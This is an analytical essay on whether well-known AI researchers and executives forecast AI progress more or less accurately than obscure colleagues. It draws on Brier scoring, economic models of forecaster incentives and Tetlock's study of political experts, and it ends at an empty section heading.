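# Does Public Prominence Predict the Accuracy of AI Researchers' Forecasts?

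## What counts as prominence and how forecasts are scored

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are claims about what AI systems will be able to do, and by when. The most widely repeated ones give a date for human-level AI, meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can. Many people in the field call this artificial general intelligence (AGI), though their definitions vary. The public and governments hear such forecasts mostly from a small number of well-known researchers and company heads. Nobody seems to have directly measured whether those people forecast better or worse than their less famous colleagues. No published study appears to take a fair sample of AI researchers, score their forecasts, and compare the scores with how well known each person is.

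A minister might hear from a famous researcher that human-level AI is three years away. If the forecast is right, plans for schools, pensions and defence need rewriting now, but rewriting them would be an expensive mistake if it is wrong. The minister can't check the technical argument and has to rely mostly on the researcher's reputation.

In a budget speech in May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, said people had expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." More than 70 AI scientists wrote to ask her to retract the statement, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. The letter had more than 200 signatures by mid-November, according to *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* by Shrishak and Birhane (2025), two critics of the Commission. The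 Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked the Commission what the claim was based on, and the Commission answered about three months later. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), it cited its staff's professional knowledge, the scientific literature, and four experts: Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor who won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, and the chief executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. In their letter, reposted in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* by peberanek (2025), the scientists mentioned only the three executives and called their statements marketing driven by profit and ideology.

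So the dispute was largely about who the speakers were and what they stood to gain. A record of how their earlier forecasts turned out would have been more useful to both sides.

### Kinds of prominence

To a minister, prominence means how visible someone is. Studying it requires something countable, and the usual measures are media appearances, citations by other scientists, prizes, places on lists of influential people, follower counts and executive positions. These measures overlap less than one might expect.

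Citations are one measure of prominence. *The most-cited papers of the twenty-first century* (Pearson, Ledford and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) ranks the 25 most-cited scientific papers published since 2000. The top paper came from four researchers then at Microsoft Research Asia (Bela, *South China Morning Post*). It introduced residual networks, or ResNets, which made it possible to train neural networks hundreds of layers deep. Before that, very deep networks often performed worse than shallower ones. The four researchers were Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun (IEEE, *Residual neural networks*), and probably few ministers could name any of them.

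Media visibility is much more closely tied to the position a person holds. When TIME magazine made "the architects of AI" its Person of the Year for 2025, one cover showed eight people. Fortune's *Time names the architects of AI* (2025) identifies seven of them by the company or division they run. The eighth, the AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li, had launched a startup the year before.

TIME's annual list of the 100 most influential people in AI covers a wider range of people. In *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI*, the magazine's editor, Jacobs (2023), explained that editors and reporters spent months gathering recommendations for the first edition and cut hundreds of nominations down to the final group. Jacobs described the result as a map of "relationships and power centers". The article does not mention forecasting accuracy. The 2023 list ranged from Sneha Revanur, an 18-year-old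 activist, to Geoffrey Hinton, a 76-year-old researcher, and included Sayash Kapoor, then a graduate student, as Princeton University's *TIME magazine's TIME100 Artificial Intelligence list honors six Princetonians* (2023) records. TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2026* (2026) lists Altman and Amodei alongside the actor Ben Affleck and the publisher of *The New York Times*.

Hinton is prominent by most of the measures. He co-authored two of the 25 papers on the *Nature* list, according to the University of Toronto's *Four papers authored by U of T scholars*, and newspapers call him the "godfather of AI", though he had given up his post at Google by the time TIME listed him. Most people's standing varies more from one measure to another. If a study found that heavily cited researchers forecast well, the minister would learn something about Hinton and He, but very little about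 Huang, whose standing comes from running a chip company.

### Probabilities, calibration and the Brier score

Accuracy is how close someone's stated forecasts come to what happened, over many questions. Each forecast is a probability, such as a 70% chance that some event happens by the end of 2027. When the date arrives, someone resolves the question by applying criteria fixed in advance and recording 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The closer the forecast is to that number, the more accurate it is. "Being right or wrong is a matter of degree," the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run forecasting tournaments since the mid-1980s, told Knowledge at Wharton.

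A good forecaster needs two skills. One is calibration, the match between the probabilities someone states and how often such events occur. Someone is overconfident if the events they give a 90% chance happen only 70% of the time, which Tetlock reports as the average for political experts. The other skill is discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

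The Brier score, which dates from 1950, combines both skills in one number. Take the gap between the probability and the outcome, square it, and average over all the questions:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the person gave to event $i$, $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and $N$ is the number of questions. Lower scores are better, from 0 for a perfect forecaster to 1 for someone who is certain and wrong every time.

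Suppose there are ten questions and six of the events happen. A cautious forecaster says 60% each time. The gap between forecast and outcome is 0.4 for the six events that happen, which squares to 0.16, and 0.6 for the other four, which squares to 0.36. The total is 2.40 and the average is 0.24. A confident forecaster says 95% each time, which adds only 0.0025 for each event that happens but 0.9025 for each that doesn't. The total is 3.625 and the average is 0.3625. The confident forecaster leaned the right way, since most of the events happened, but still scored worse than the cautious one and worse than someone who says 50% every time, whose average would be 0.25.

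| What the forecaster says, when six of ten events happen | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 95% every time | 0.3625 |
| 50% every time | 0.25 |
| 60% every time | 0.24 |
| 80% on five questions (four happen), 40% on the other five (two happen) | 0.20 |

A little algebra shows where the difference comes from. If a share $q$ of the events happens and the forecaster gives the same probability $p$ to all of them, the score is

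$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The second term, 0.24 here, is the same for everyone who gives one number for all ten questions. The first term is the penalty for bad calibration, which is 0 for the cautious speaker and 0.35 squared, or 0.1225, for the confident one. Because that term is smallest when $p$ equals $q$, forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Forecasters can get below 0.24 only by discriminating, that is, by separating the likelier events from the less likely, as the forecaster in the last row does.

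One famous correct prediction is very weak evidence of a person's forecasting skill. On any single one of those ten questions, the confident speaker has a 60% chance of looking like the better forecaster, because 0.0025 beats 0.16 whenever the event happens. The overconfidence hurts the score only when the event doesn't happen. If each event independently has a 60% chance of happening, the confident speaker still has about a one in six chance of coming out ahead after ten questions, which requires at least eight of the events to happen. After fifty questions, the chance is below one in a hundred.

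### Forecasts that nobody can score

Most of what the minister hears can't be scored with the formula. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, is more careful than most. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, and he has also proposed what Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, calls the Einstein Test. It would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and check whether it can derive general relativity. In October 2026 he put AGI two to three years away, but he attached no probability. A scorer would have to guess one, and the score depends on that guess. If AGI hasn't arrived by October 2029, his score on that question is 0.9025 if he meant 95% and 0.36 if he meant 60%.

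His predicted dates also changed during the year. According to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report, in April he thought AGI very likely within five years, and in June he expected it in three to five years, give or take a year. Changing a forecast is reasonable, and Tetlock counts being too slow to change one's mind among the more common errors in analysis. But if AGI arrives in early 2031, his April and June forecasts will look right and his October forecast wrong, so admirers and critics could each quote the ones that suit them. A fair scorer would have to count all three, each from the date he made it.

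Some forecasts are worded too loosely to be scored at all. In spring 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted Amodei as saying that AI matching or beating humans "could come as early as 2026", and Altman as writing that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view". Nothing that happens by the end of 2026 could show either statement to be false.

AGI also has no agreed definition. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, company president Greg Brockman told reporters, "I think we're there," but left readers to decide for themselves (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). At the same briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Huang agreed that AGI had arrived, but the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh disagreed and offered to eat his hat if nobody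 could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't (Information Age, 2026, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*). The same article gives two definitions that OpenAI itself has used. One requires systems to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and the other requires only that they be "generally smarter than humans".

Suppose someone in early 2025 gave a 90% chance to AGI by the end of 2026. That forecast scores 0.01, close to perfect, if Brockman is the judge and 0.81 if Walsh is, even though both are looking at the same model.

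A narrower question would have avoided this. Astra did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a test for comparing AI with human performance, and a forecast that some model would pass a given score by a given date would have resolved with little dispute. But the ARC Prize Foundation, which uses the test, said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, and Walsh objected that the test covers only one part of intelligence. This is a real drawback of scoring, since the questions with clear answers are seldom quite the ones the minister asked.

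### What a direct test would need

A direct test would choose researchers before anyone looked at their predictions. Choosing them for their well-remembered forecasts would bias the result, since forecasts are often remembered because they came true or failed spectacularly. The sample should range from famous to obscure but include only AI researchers, because comparing famous researchers with the general public would confuse the effect of fame with that of knowing the subject. The testers should also record each person's prominence, by several measures, before the outcomes are known. Otherwise they will find that accurate people are famous partly because some of them became famous for being accurate.

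Everyone would then answer the same questions at about the same time. Otherwise their scores wouldn't be comparable, because a person can get an excellent Brier score by forecasting only near-certainties, and an event is easier to forecast a month ahead than five years ahead.

Each question needs resolution criteria before anyone answers it. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that when a question is ambiguous, people with opposite views can each claim to have been more accurate. Their panel, which invited TIME's 2023 and 2024 honorees among many other experts, is the closest so far to this design. Good criteria are hard to write, and Murphy and colleagues had to drop a question about AI use in school teaching because so many respondents misread it.

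A person's score has to count every forecast they made, even the embarrassing ones and the ones they later revised. It also has to cover many forecasts, as the ten-question example shows.

Even a test like this would leave the minister unsure whose long-run forecasts to trust. Questions that resolve within a year or two are about benchmark scores, investment and adoption, while the question of when human-level AI will arrive may stay open for much longer. Murphy and colleagues plan to use short-run accuracy as a guide to whose long-run forecasts deserve trust. That seems sensible, but it assumes that skill at short-run forecasting carries over to long-run forecasting, and nobody has yet shown that it does for AI.

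### Three claims that people confuse

People who distrust famous forecasters tend to confuse three claims: that famous people are less accurate, that they are more overconfident, and that fame does not predict accuracy. Each claim requires different evidence and would lead to different advice for the minister.

If famous researchers are less accurate, they get worse scores than their obscure colleagues on the same questions, and the minister should trust their forecasts less. Tetlock makes this kind of claim about politics, where he finds that the pundits the media seek out most make worse forecasts on average. He also finds that events experts call 90% likely happen about 70% of the time, but that result covers political experts in general, so by itself it is not evidence about the famous ones.

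Overconfidence is a fault of calibration only, so an overconfident forecaster can still be the most accurate in a group. On the same ten questions, a famous forecaster might say 95% for six, of which five happen, and 5% for the other four, of which one happens. Both numbers are too extreme, but the forecaster scores 0.1825, which is better than the 0.24 of the perfectly calibrated speaker who says 60% to everything, because the famous forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. A minister who knew this record should still listen to the forecaster, but read 95% as about 83% and 5% as about 25%. That correction lowers the score on these questions to about 0.16.

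If fame carries no information about accuracy, researchers' scores are unrelated to their prominence. The minister should then give the famous researcher the same weight as any other competent one, which might be quite a lot. This claim is also the easiest to believe on thin evidence, because a study of thirty people that finds no link between fame and accuracy may just have been too small to detect one.

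## Why fame could go with worse or better forecasts

There are good arguments for expecting famous forecasters to do worse than obscure ones, and for expecting them to do better. Most come from economics, where forecasters have published numerical forecasts under their own names for decades.

### Rewards for standing out

The average of many economists' forecasts is usually more accurate than almost any one of them. Newsletters publish that average, so an economist who cared only about accuracy could copy it. Many don't. One reason, Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) suggest in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, is that employers pay forecasters partly for publicity.

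In their model, all forecasters have the same information and agree on how likely each outcome is. A forecaster's pay falls with the square of the error. It also includes a bonus for naming exactly the right number, which everyone who named it has to share. The expected pay from forecasting $x$ is

$$E[w(x)] = w^* - s(\mu - x)^2 + b\,\frac{P f(x)}{n(x)}$$

Here $w^*$ is a fixed amount, $\mu$ is the expected outcome, $f(x)$ is the chance that $x$ happens, $n(x)$ is the number of people forecasting it, and $P$ is what the publicity is worth. The employer sets $s$ and $b$, the weights on accuracy and publicity.

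Suppose a hundred economists agree that growth next year has a 60% chance of being 2%, a 20% chance of being 1% and a 20% chance of being 3%. If they are paid only for accuracy, all of them forecast 2%. If they are paid only for publicity, 60 forecast 2%, 20 forecast 1% and 20 forecast 3%, because with that split everyone expects the same bonus and nobody gains by switching. Forty of them are then publishing forecasts they think are unlikely to be right. If growth turns out to be 3%, the twenty who forecast it get their names in the paper, although they knew no more than anyone else.

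The model predicts that forecasters who depend most on publicity will differ most from the consensus. Laster and colleagues tested this on twenty years of US growth forecasts. Independent forecasters differed from the consensus by 0.82 percentage points on average, and economists at industrial companies by 0.37. The independents also had the largest errors. This is indirect evidence, since nobody knows what the independents privately believed.

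*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that caring about one's reputation can also pull a forecaster towards the consensus. Suppose the consensus is 2% growth, an economist's own data point to 4%, and the two deserve equal weight. The honest forecast is then 3%. An audience that expects honesty will infer that the data pointed to 4%, and will later judge the data by how far 4% was from actual growth. But the economist expects growth of 3%, so would rather the audience thought the data had pointed to 3%, and can achieve this by forecasting 2.5%. An audience that understands this incentive will stop taking the forecast at face value, and the economist can then credibly convey only whether the data lie above or below the consensus.

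The incentive reverses in a contest where only the closest forecaster wins, because someone who makes a correct forecast far from the consensus shares the prize with few rivals. With very many contestants, the same economist would forecast about 3.2%.

Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, estimated which incentive was stronger among economists who gave *Business Week* their growth forecasts between 1972 and 2004. The economists put a weight of about 0.27 on their private information, while honest forecasters would have put about 0.13. This suggests that the incentive to stand out, as in a contest, was stronger. But the authors acknowledge that sincere overconfidence would also lead forecasters to put too much weight on their private information.

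These models concern forecasts of a quantity, such as growth, but the contest argument applies to probabilities too. LeCompte's *Why Gurus Go to Extremes* summarises a 2007 paper in which Lichtendahl and Winkler argue that forecasters competing on rank have good reason to state extreme probabilities. The earlier ten-question example shows why, because the confident speaker was more likely than not to win on any single question.

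In all of these contests, the bold forecaster occasionally has to be right. Laster and colleagues also describe a cruder possibility, the "Rolodex hypothesis", in which journalists who want a range of views keep calling people who always hold an extreme one, whether or not they turn out to be right. That seems closer to how a television producer would book a guest to talk about AI. It would favour perennial optimists and pessimists, and probably the people Tetlock calls hedgehogs, who explain most things by one big idea. FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011) quotes Eric Falkenstein, who once worked in an economics department, on the commercial problem: "no one wants to listen to an honest forecaster".

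### Fame from one lucky call

Fame could go with bad forecasts even if every forecaster were sincere and indifferent to publicity. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening, and a moderate forecaster says 5% while a bold one says 90%. The moderate forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.05 × 0.9025 + 0.95 × 0.0025, or 0.0475. The bold forecaster's is 0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.81, or 0.77, which is much worse, since lower scores are better. Yet if the event happens, people will celebrate only the bold forecaster, and the moderate one will look foolish despite having the probability exactly right.

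If a hundred bold forecasters each back a different long shot of this kind, about five will be right. Those five may become famous, but their next forecasts will be as bad as the rest of the group's.

Denrell and Fang's *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) goes further, arguing that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. The paper has a formal model, two laboratory experiments and data from professional forecasters. According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, the reasoning is that extreme outcomes are rare, so people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them. People who overreact to a hint predict them often, so they get more of them right.

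An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose sales of new products follow a bell curve, and a "big hit" is a product that sells more than two standard deviations above average, which about one in 44 products does. Forecasters see a noisy hint of each product's sales, and the noise varies as much as the sales do. The best forecast then goes only halfway from the average to the hint, while a careless forecaster takes the hint at face value. The careless forecaster's mean squared error is twice as large, but he also correctly calls about ten times as many big hits, because the careful forecaster hardly ever predicts any. When the careful forecaster does predict a big hit, it comes true about 61% of the time, against 18% for the careless one. The share of calls that succeed is therefore a better guide to accuracy here than the number of successes, which is misleading.

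The field data come from a *Wall Street Journal* survey that asked about 50 economists for predictions every six months. According to FT Alphaville, Denrell and Fang used the rounds from July 2002 to July 2005 and counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction. The analyst with the most correct extreme calls (six) had the worst overall record. Denrell (2013) reports in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that this analyst's forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other experts.

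Daily Speculations, an investors' blog, reports a correlation of 0.53 between the study's measure of extreme forecasting and average error. It objects that three years is a short period and that the correlation is partly built in, because people who often make extreme forecasts will tend to have large errors. The second objection doesn't seem very damaging to the paper's main claim to me, since the paper describes the same habit producing both the successes and the errors.

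The short period is a bigger problem, because seven survey rounds contain few independent surprises. In a more turbulent three years, the bold economists might have been more accurate than the others. The data also can't distinguish poor judgment from bold forecasts made to get attention. Denrell says he chose this survey because its forecasters had no incentive to be optimistic, but Laster and colleagues use the same survey as an example of a contest, because the *Journal* featured its most accurate participant in a separate article.

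The study also didn't measure fame. Denrell and Fang counted extreme forecasts, which may not have made anyone well known, although Warwick Business School's *those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* describes the losers as "well-known" and the winners as "little known".

Denrell gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, who correctly predicted high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. Sohn credited a visit to a Californian company that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous rounds, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55. His success looks like luck, but three rounds are too few to be sure. About two decades later, The Wall Street Journal also congratulated Sohn and four other economists on their forecasts from January 2024.

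### When the bold forecasters are right

The result in the 5% example depends on the event being unlikely. If the moderate still says 5% and the bold forecaster 90%, but the true chance is 60%, the moderate's expected score rises to 0.5425 and the bold forecaster's falls to 0.33.

| True chance of the event | Moderate, who says 5% | Bold, who says 90% | Someone who states the true chance |
|---|---|---|---|
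| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.77 | 0.0475 |
| 47.5% | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.5425 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

The bold forecaster does better whenever the true chance is above 47.5%, halfway between the two forecasts. So people famous for predicting early breakthroughs will have good records if the field keeps moving faster than the consensus expects, and poor records if it moves slowly. Recent AI progress has been faster than most forecasts predicted.

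That helps everyone who leaned towards early dates, including those who did so by temperament or to sell something. It hurts bold sceptics, who may be just as famous. Someone who says 1% when the true chance is 60% can expect a score of 0.59, worse than the moderate's. A study that pooled famous optimists with famous sceptics might therefore find no link between fame and accuracy, even though accuracy depended heavily on whether a bold forecaster was an optimist or a sceptic.

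A run of good scores in such a period is also weaker evidence of skill than it looks. If one underlying surprise, such as larger models working better than expected, settles fifty questions, the optimists' correct forecasts on those questions should count as a single success.

### Commercial interest in short timelines

An AI company that needs investors has a reason to say that human-level AI is close. The scientists who wrote to von der Leyen made this complaint about Amodei, Huang and Altman. Short timelines can also help campaigners who raise money to prevent AI disasters.

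When Marinovic and colleagues add a reward for optimism to their model, forecasts become more optimistic. The shift is larger when the forecaster's private information is better and when public information is worse. Well-informed people normally change their forecasts a lot in response to new information, so they have to make a bigger change to pretend they have seen better news. If the same holds for AI, the people who know most about unreleased systems would also give the most slanted forecasts.

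The evidence from finance is mixed. Marinovic and colleagues cite Hong and Kubik, who found that optimistic stock analysts had more successful careers than equally accurate peers. They also cite Fang and Yasuda, who found that a personal reputation restrains analysts with conflicts of interest. If that holds in AI, fame could reduce the slant, because famous people have more to lose from a failed forecast. But this requires someone to keep track of failed forecasts, which is difficult when forecasts are vague.

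### Reasons to expect famous people to do better

Some people become famous because they were right, and being right is at least some evidence of skill. How likely they are to be skilled also depends on how common skill is. Suppose one forecaster in a hundred is skilled and gets half of all long-shot calls right, while the rest get 5% right. After one correct call, the chance that the caller is skilled is only about 9%. After two it is about 50%, and after three about 91%. If one forecaster in ten is skilled, a single correct call raises the chance to about 53%.

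Denrell thinks that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to reflect luck than foresight. That is reasonable if foresight is rare, but nobody knows how rare it is among AI researchers. The arithmetic also assumes that the predictions are independent and that the forecaster made no failed ones.

One can also judge a forecast by the reasons the forecaster gave. FT Alphaville praised the arguments in a 2006 speech by the economist Nouriel Roubini, who predicted that a housing collapse would spread through the financial system. The blog said the speech would have been useful even if the recession had turned out milder.

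Inside knowledge is probably the best reason to listen to the head of an AI company, who can see results from a model months before the public does. Suppose outsiders give a 50% chance that a model will pass a test within six months, while a well-calibrated insider who has seen early results can say 90% or 10%. The insider's expected Brier score is 0.09, against 0.25 for the outsiders. On a question about the world in five years, the same results might only move the insider to 55% or 45%, for an expected score of 0.2475, which is barely better than the outsiders' 0.25.

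Inside knowledge also gives people an honest reason to make bold forecasts. In the models that Marinovic and colleagues review, forecasters who know their information is good move further from the consensus, partly because an extreme forecast makes their information look precise. The review cites Clement and Tse, who found that stock analysts' bold forecasts were more accurate than those that stayed close to other analysts' forecasts. But boldness is hard for listeners to interpret, because someone with no special information can make the same forecast.

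Famous people may also have the power to make their predictions come true. Ottaviani and Sørensen assume in their basic model that forecasters can't affect the outcome. That is reasonable for an economist predicting national growth, but not for a chief executive predicting the company's next product. The executive can move staff and money towards the goal, or delay a launch that would prove the forecast wrong. If the target is as vague as AGI, an executive can announce that the company has reached it, as Brockman more or less did with Astra.

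This kind of accuracy is real, and it is useful to anyone who wants to know what the company will release. But it is weak evidence that the executive can predict things outside the company's control, such as how quickly hospitals will adopt AI or whether AI will raise unemployment.

Influence can also make a forecast fail. The analyst Meredith Whitney predicted widespread defaults on American municipal debt, and FT Alphaville quotes Henry Blodget's defence that, right or wrong, her prediction had alerted the whole country to the budget shortfalls. If her warning had led officials to fix their budgets and avoid default, her forecasting score would have suffered. A famous researcher who warns of an AI disaster runs the same risk, unlike an obscure researcher with the same view.

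### What the data could show

These explanations lead to different predictions, so a good dataset could tell many of them apart.

| Mechanism | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Incentive to stand out | Famous people are further from the consensus, and their errors lie on the side to which they leaned |
| Media demand for extreme views | Famous people lean the same way year after year, and coverage rises with boldness even when accuracy doesn't |
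| One lucky call | Without the famous success, the person's record is ordinary or poor, both before and after it |
| Commercial interest | Predicted dates are too early on average, especially from people who stand to gain |
| Fame earned by being right | People who were accurate before they became famous stay accurate on new, unrelated questions |
| Inside knowledge | Insiders do better on questions that resolve soon, and the advantage shrinks for later dates |
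| Power over the outcome | Executives do better on their own company's actions than on their rivals' |

Economists have already tried some of these tests. Laster and colleagues report that Ehrbeck and Waldmann checked whether forecasters of US interest rates erred in the direction they leaned. For every 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) that forecasters went above the previous month's consensus, their error rose by 5.6 to 7.9 basis points, so most of the deviation was error. Laster and colleagues also checked whether success lasts. Of 38 firms forecasting US growth, four beat the consensus in the first half of the period, and none of those four did so in the second half.

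Another test would compare people's public forecasts with their anonymous ones, which bring them no publicity, but it may not work well. Marinovic and colleagues found that economists' forecasts were more spread out in an anonymous survey than in a named one, and people in the industry told them that forecasters often submit the same numbers to both surveys.

A sample of AI forecasts drawn only from years of rapid progress would make anyone who favoured early dates look accurate, whichever mechanism had made them famous. The test also needs questions on which progress fell short of expectations, or at least questions on which either the famous optimists or the famous sceptics could have been proved wrong.

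## Tetlock's twenty-year study of political experts

People who say that famous experts forecast badly usually rely on Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, a 2005 book that reports about twenty years of scored predictions on politics and economics. The book has weak evidence that famous experts are less accurate and better evidence that they are more overconfident. Its firmest result about individual experts concerns how they think.

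### The experts and the questions

Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007, *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*). They came from universities, government, think tanks, business and journalism. They typically had a doctorate and averaged twelve years' experience in their field (Collins, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*).

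Tetlock told Shrink Rap Radio, a psychology podcast, that he asked experts about growth, inflation, unemployment and stock markets, about which leaders and parties would hold power, and about whether countries would break up. A question usually offered three outcomes. For example, growth could be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and a government could lose ground at the next election, hold its position or gain. The experts divided ten points among the three outcomes, so 6, 3 and 1 meant probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%.

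Summaries disagree about how many forecasts the study produced. Tschoegl and Armstrong give 82,361 by 2003. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), which Tetlock co-wrote, gives about 29,000, and an essay by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011) gives some 28,000. The three-way answers probably explain most of the gap. If every probability counts as a forecast, each answered question produces three, so 82,361 forecasts would come from about 27,450 answered questions. This can't be the full explanation, because 82,361 isn't divisible by three. The total would average roughly 97 questions per expert, which would be plenty for telling skill from luck if the questions were independent. Many probably weren't, since one recession can determine the answers to several.

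Tetlock also asked people about subjects outside their specialty, and called them "dilettantes" on those subjects. A Soviet specialist, for example, would count as a dilettante on Canada. Tetlock scored everyone on calibration and discrimination, the two skills that the Brier score combines.

### Experts against chance and simple rules

Tetlock's benchmark for chance was an imaginary chimp that gives each of the three outcomes a probability of one third. He also compared the experts with formulas that extrapolate from the recent past. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, lists the results on a composite score that puts the average expert at zero. Higher scores are better, unlike with the Brier score.

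| Forecaster or method | Score |
|---|---|
| Statistical models using past values (autoregressive distributed lag) | 0.07 |
| Cautious extrapolation of each case's recent trend | 0.035 |
| Aggressive extrapolation of the same trend | 0.025 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Average expert | 0.00 |
| Chimp | −0.01 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |

The statistical models in the top row explained 47% of the variation in outcomes, while the best human forecasters struggled to explain more than 20%.

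A specialist can do worse than someone who knows nothing by giving too much probability to change. Suppose the status quo holds half the time, and things get better or worse a quarter of the time each. The chimp, which gives each outcome equal probability, has an expected Brier score of 0.222, averaged over the three outcomes, where lower is better. An expert who always forecasts 60% worse, 30% unchanged and 10% better has an expected score of 0.27. Someone who knows only how often each outcome occurs, and always forecasts those frequencies, has an expected score of 0.208. Tetlock's experts gave too much probability to change, and did so more on their own subjects than dilettantes did, according to LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book.

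The experts did forecast far better than one human group, Berkeley undergraduates, a result that Collins says commentators rarely mention. Tetlock doesn't think the book is a case for ignoring experts. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, he said that using it that way in the Brexit debate was a dangerous misreading.

The study does show that more expertise soon stops improving forecasts. Experts scored about the same as dilettantes, who were still sophisticated professionals. Menand's *New Yorker* review, *Everybody's an Expert*, quotes Tetlock as seeing no reason to suppose that contributors to top journals read emerging situations better than journalists or "attentive readers of the New York Times". Publishing in top journals is also a kind of prominence, and it apparently doesn't help with forecasting.

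Some individuals were consistently more accurate than others, though. LeCompte reports that the people who did well on short-range questions also did well on long-range ones, and on subjects outside their field. This gives some support to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's plan to judge long-run forecasters by their short-run accuracy, but the evidence comes from political forecasts and may not carry over to AI.

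### What Tetlock found about fame

Colvin (2006), in the *Fortune* column *Ditch the 'Experts'*, gave the popular version of the finding as "More famous = less accurate." Colvin wrote that the experts did badly whatever their degrees, experience or access to classified information, and that fame was the "one consistent differentiator" Tetlock found.

*Foxes vs Hedgehogs* gives a much less dramatic account of the same background factors. It reports that none of them had a statistically significant correlation with accuracy. Among these factors, fame had the strongest, a "mild negative correlation". Colvin seems to have mistaken the largest of several weak effects for a strong one. The post reports that the strongest correlation in the study was between accuracy and thinking style, and it was significant at the 1% level.

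A rough calculation suggests that the "mild" relationship must be very weak. In a sample of 284, a correlation has to reach about 0.12 to be significant at the usual 5% level. So if Tetlock used the whole sample, fame accounted for less than 1.5% of the variation in accuracy. The true correlation could be somewhat stronger, perhaps 0.2, or there may be no relationship at all.

Experts in demand were "more overconfident than their colleagues" who worked far from the limelight, according to a passage Menand quotes from the book. LeCompte also reports a positive correlation between overconfidence and media prominence, but doesn't give its size.

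The book does give correlations for two closely related links. "Balanced" thinkers, who tend to argue in terms of "on the one hand" and "on the other", were less overconfident (r = 0.37) and less in the limelight (r = 0.28). The correlation, r, is 0 for unrelated traits and 1 for traits that move in perfect step. If balance and prominence both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.28 means that about 59% of the more balanced half of the experts would also be in the less prominent half, compared with 50% if the traits were unrelated.

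Tetlock has sometimes claimed more than this. In a newspaper op-ed, *The problem with punditry*, he said his results showed that sceptics who suspect that fame goes with worse long-run accuracy are "closer to the truth". He argued that hedgehogs make more mistakes and also get more attention. Both may well be true, but these are modest tendencies, and together they would produce only a weak link between fame and inaccuracy. If thinking style is as closely related to accuracy as balanced thinking is to overconfidence, the correlation between fame and inaccuracy would be 0.28 × 0.37, or about 0.10. A study of 284 people would probably miss an effect that small. The op-ed is therefore compatible with the non-significant result, but "the more famous, the less accurate" is a poor summary of either.

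These figures can't show whether fame would still correlate with overconfidence among experts with similar thinking styles. If the raw correlation were 0.10, controlling for balanced thinking would remove it entirely, whereas a correlation of 0.30 would only fall to about 0.22. LeCompte, Collins, and Tschoegl and Armstrong report no test that holds thinking style fixed.

Such a test would also depend on the direction of causality. Tetlock writes that causality "surely flows in both directions", but both of his examples start from overconfidence. Overconfident experts may be more quotable and may also seek more attention. He doesn't mention in that passage that years of airtime could make an expert more confident and less balanced. If so, holding balance fixed would hide part of the effect of fame.

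The raw correlation between fame and accuracy is the relevant one when the minister deciding whom to believe knows only that a person is famous. Once the minister can read the person's arguments, how the person argues is probably a better clue than fame.

Reviewers say little about how Tetlock measured fame. The book describes experts as "in demand" and "in the limelight", and in the op-ed he wrote that hedgehogs "pile up more hits on Google". These phrases describe public attention rather than prizes or citations, so the finding on overconfidence applies more naturally to a chief executive who gives weekly interviews than to a heavily cited researcher like Kaiming He.

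### The fox-hedgehog scale

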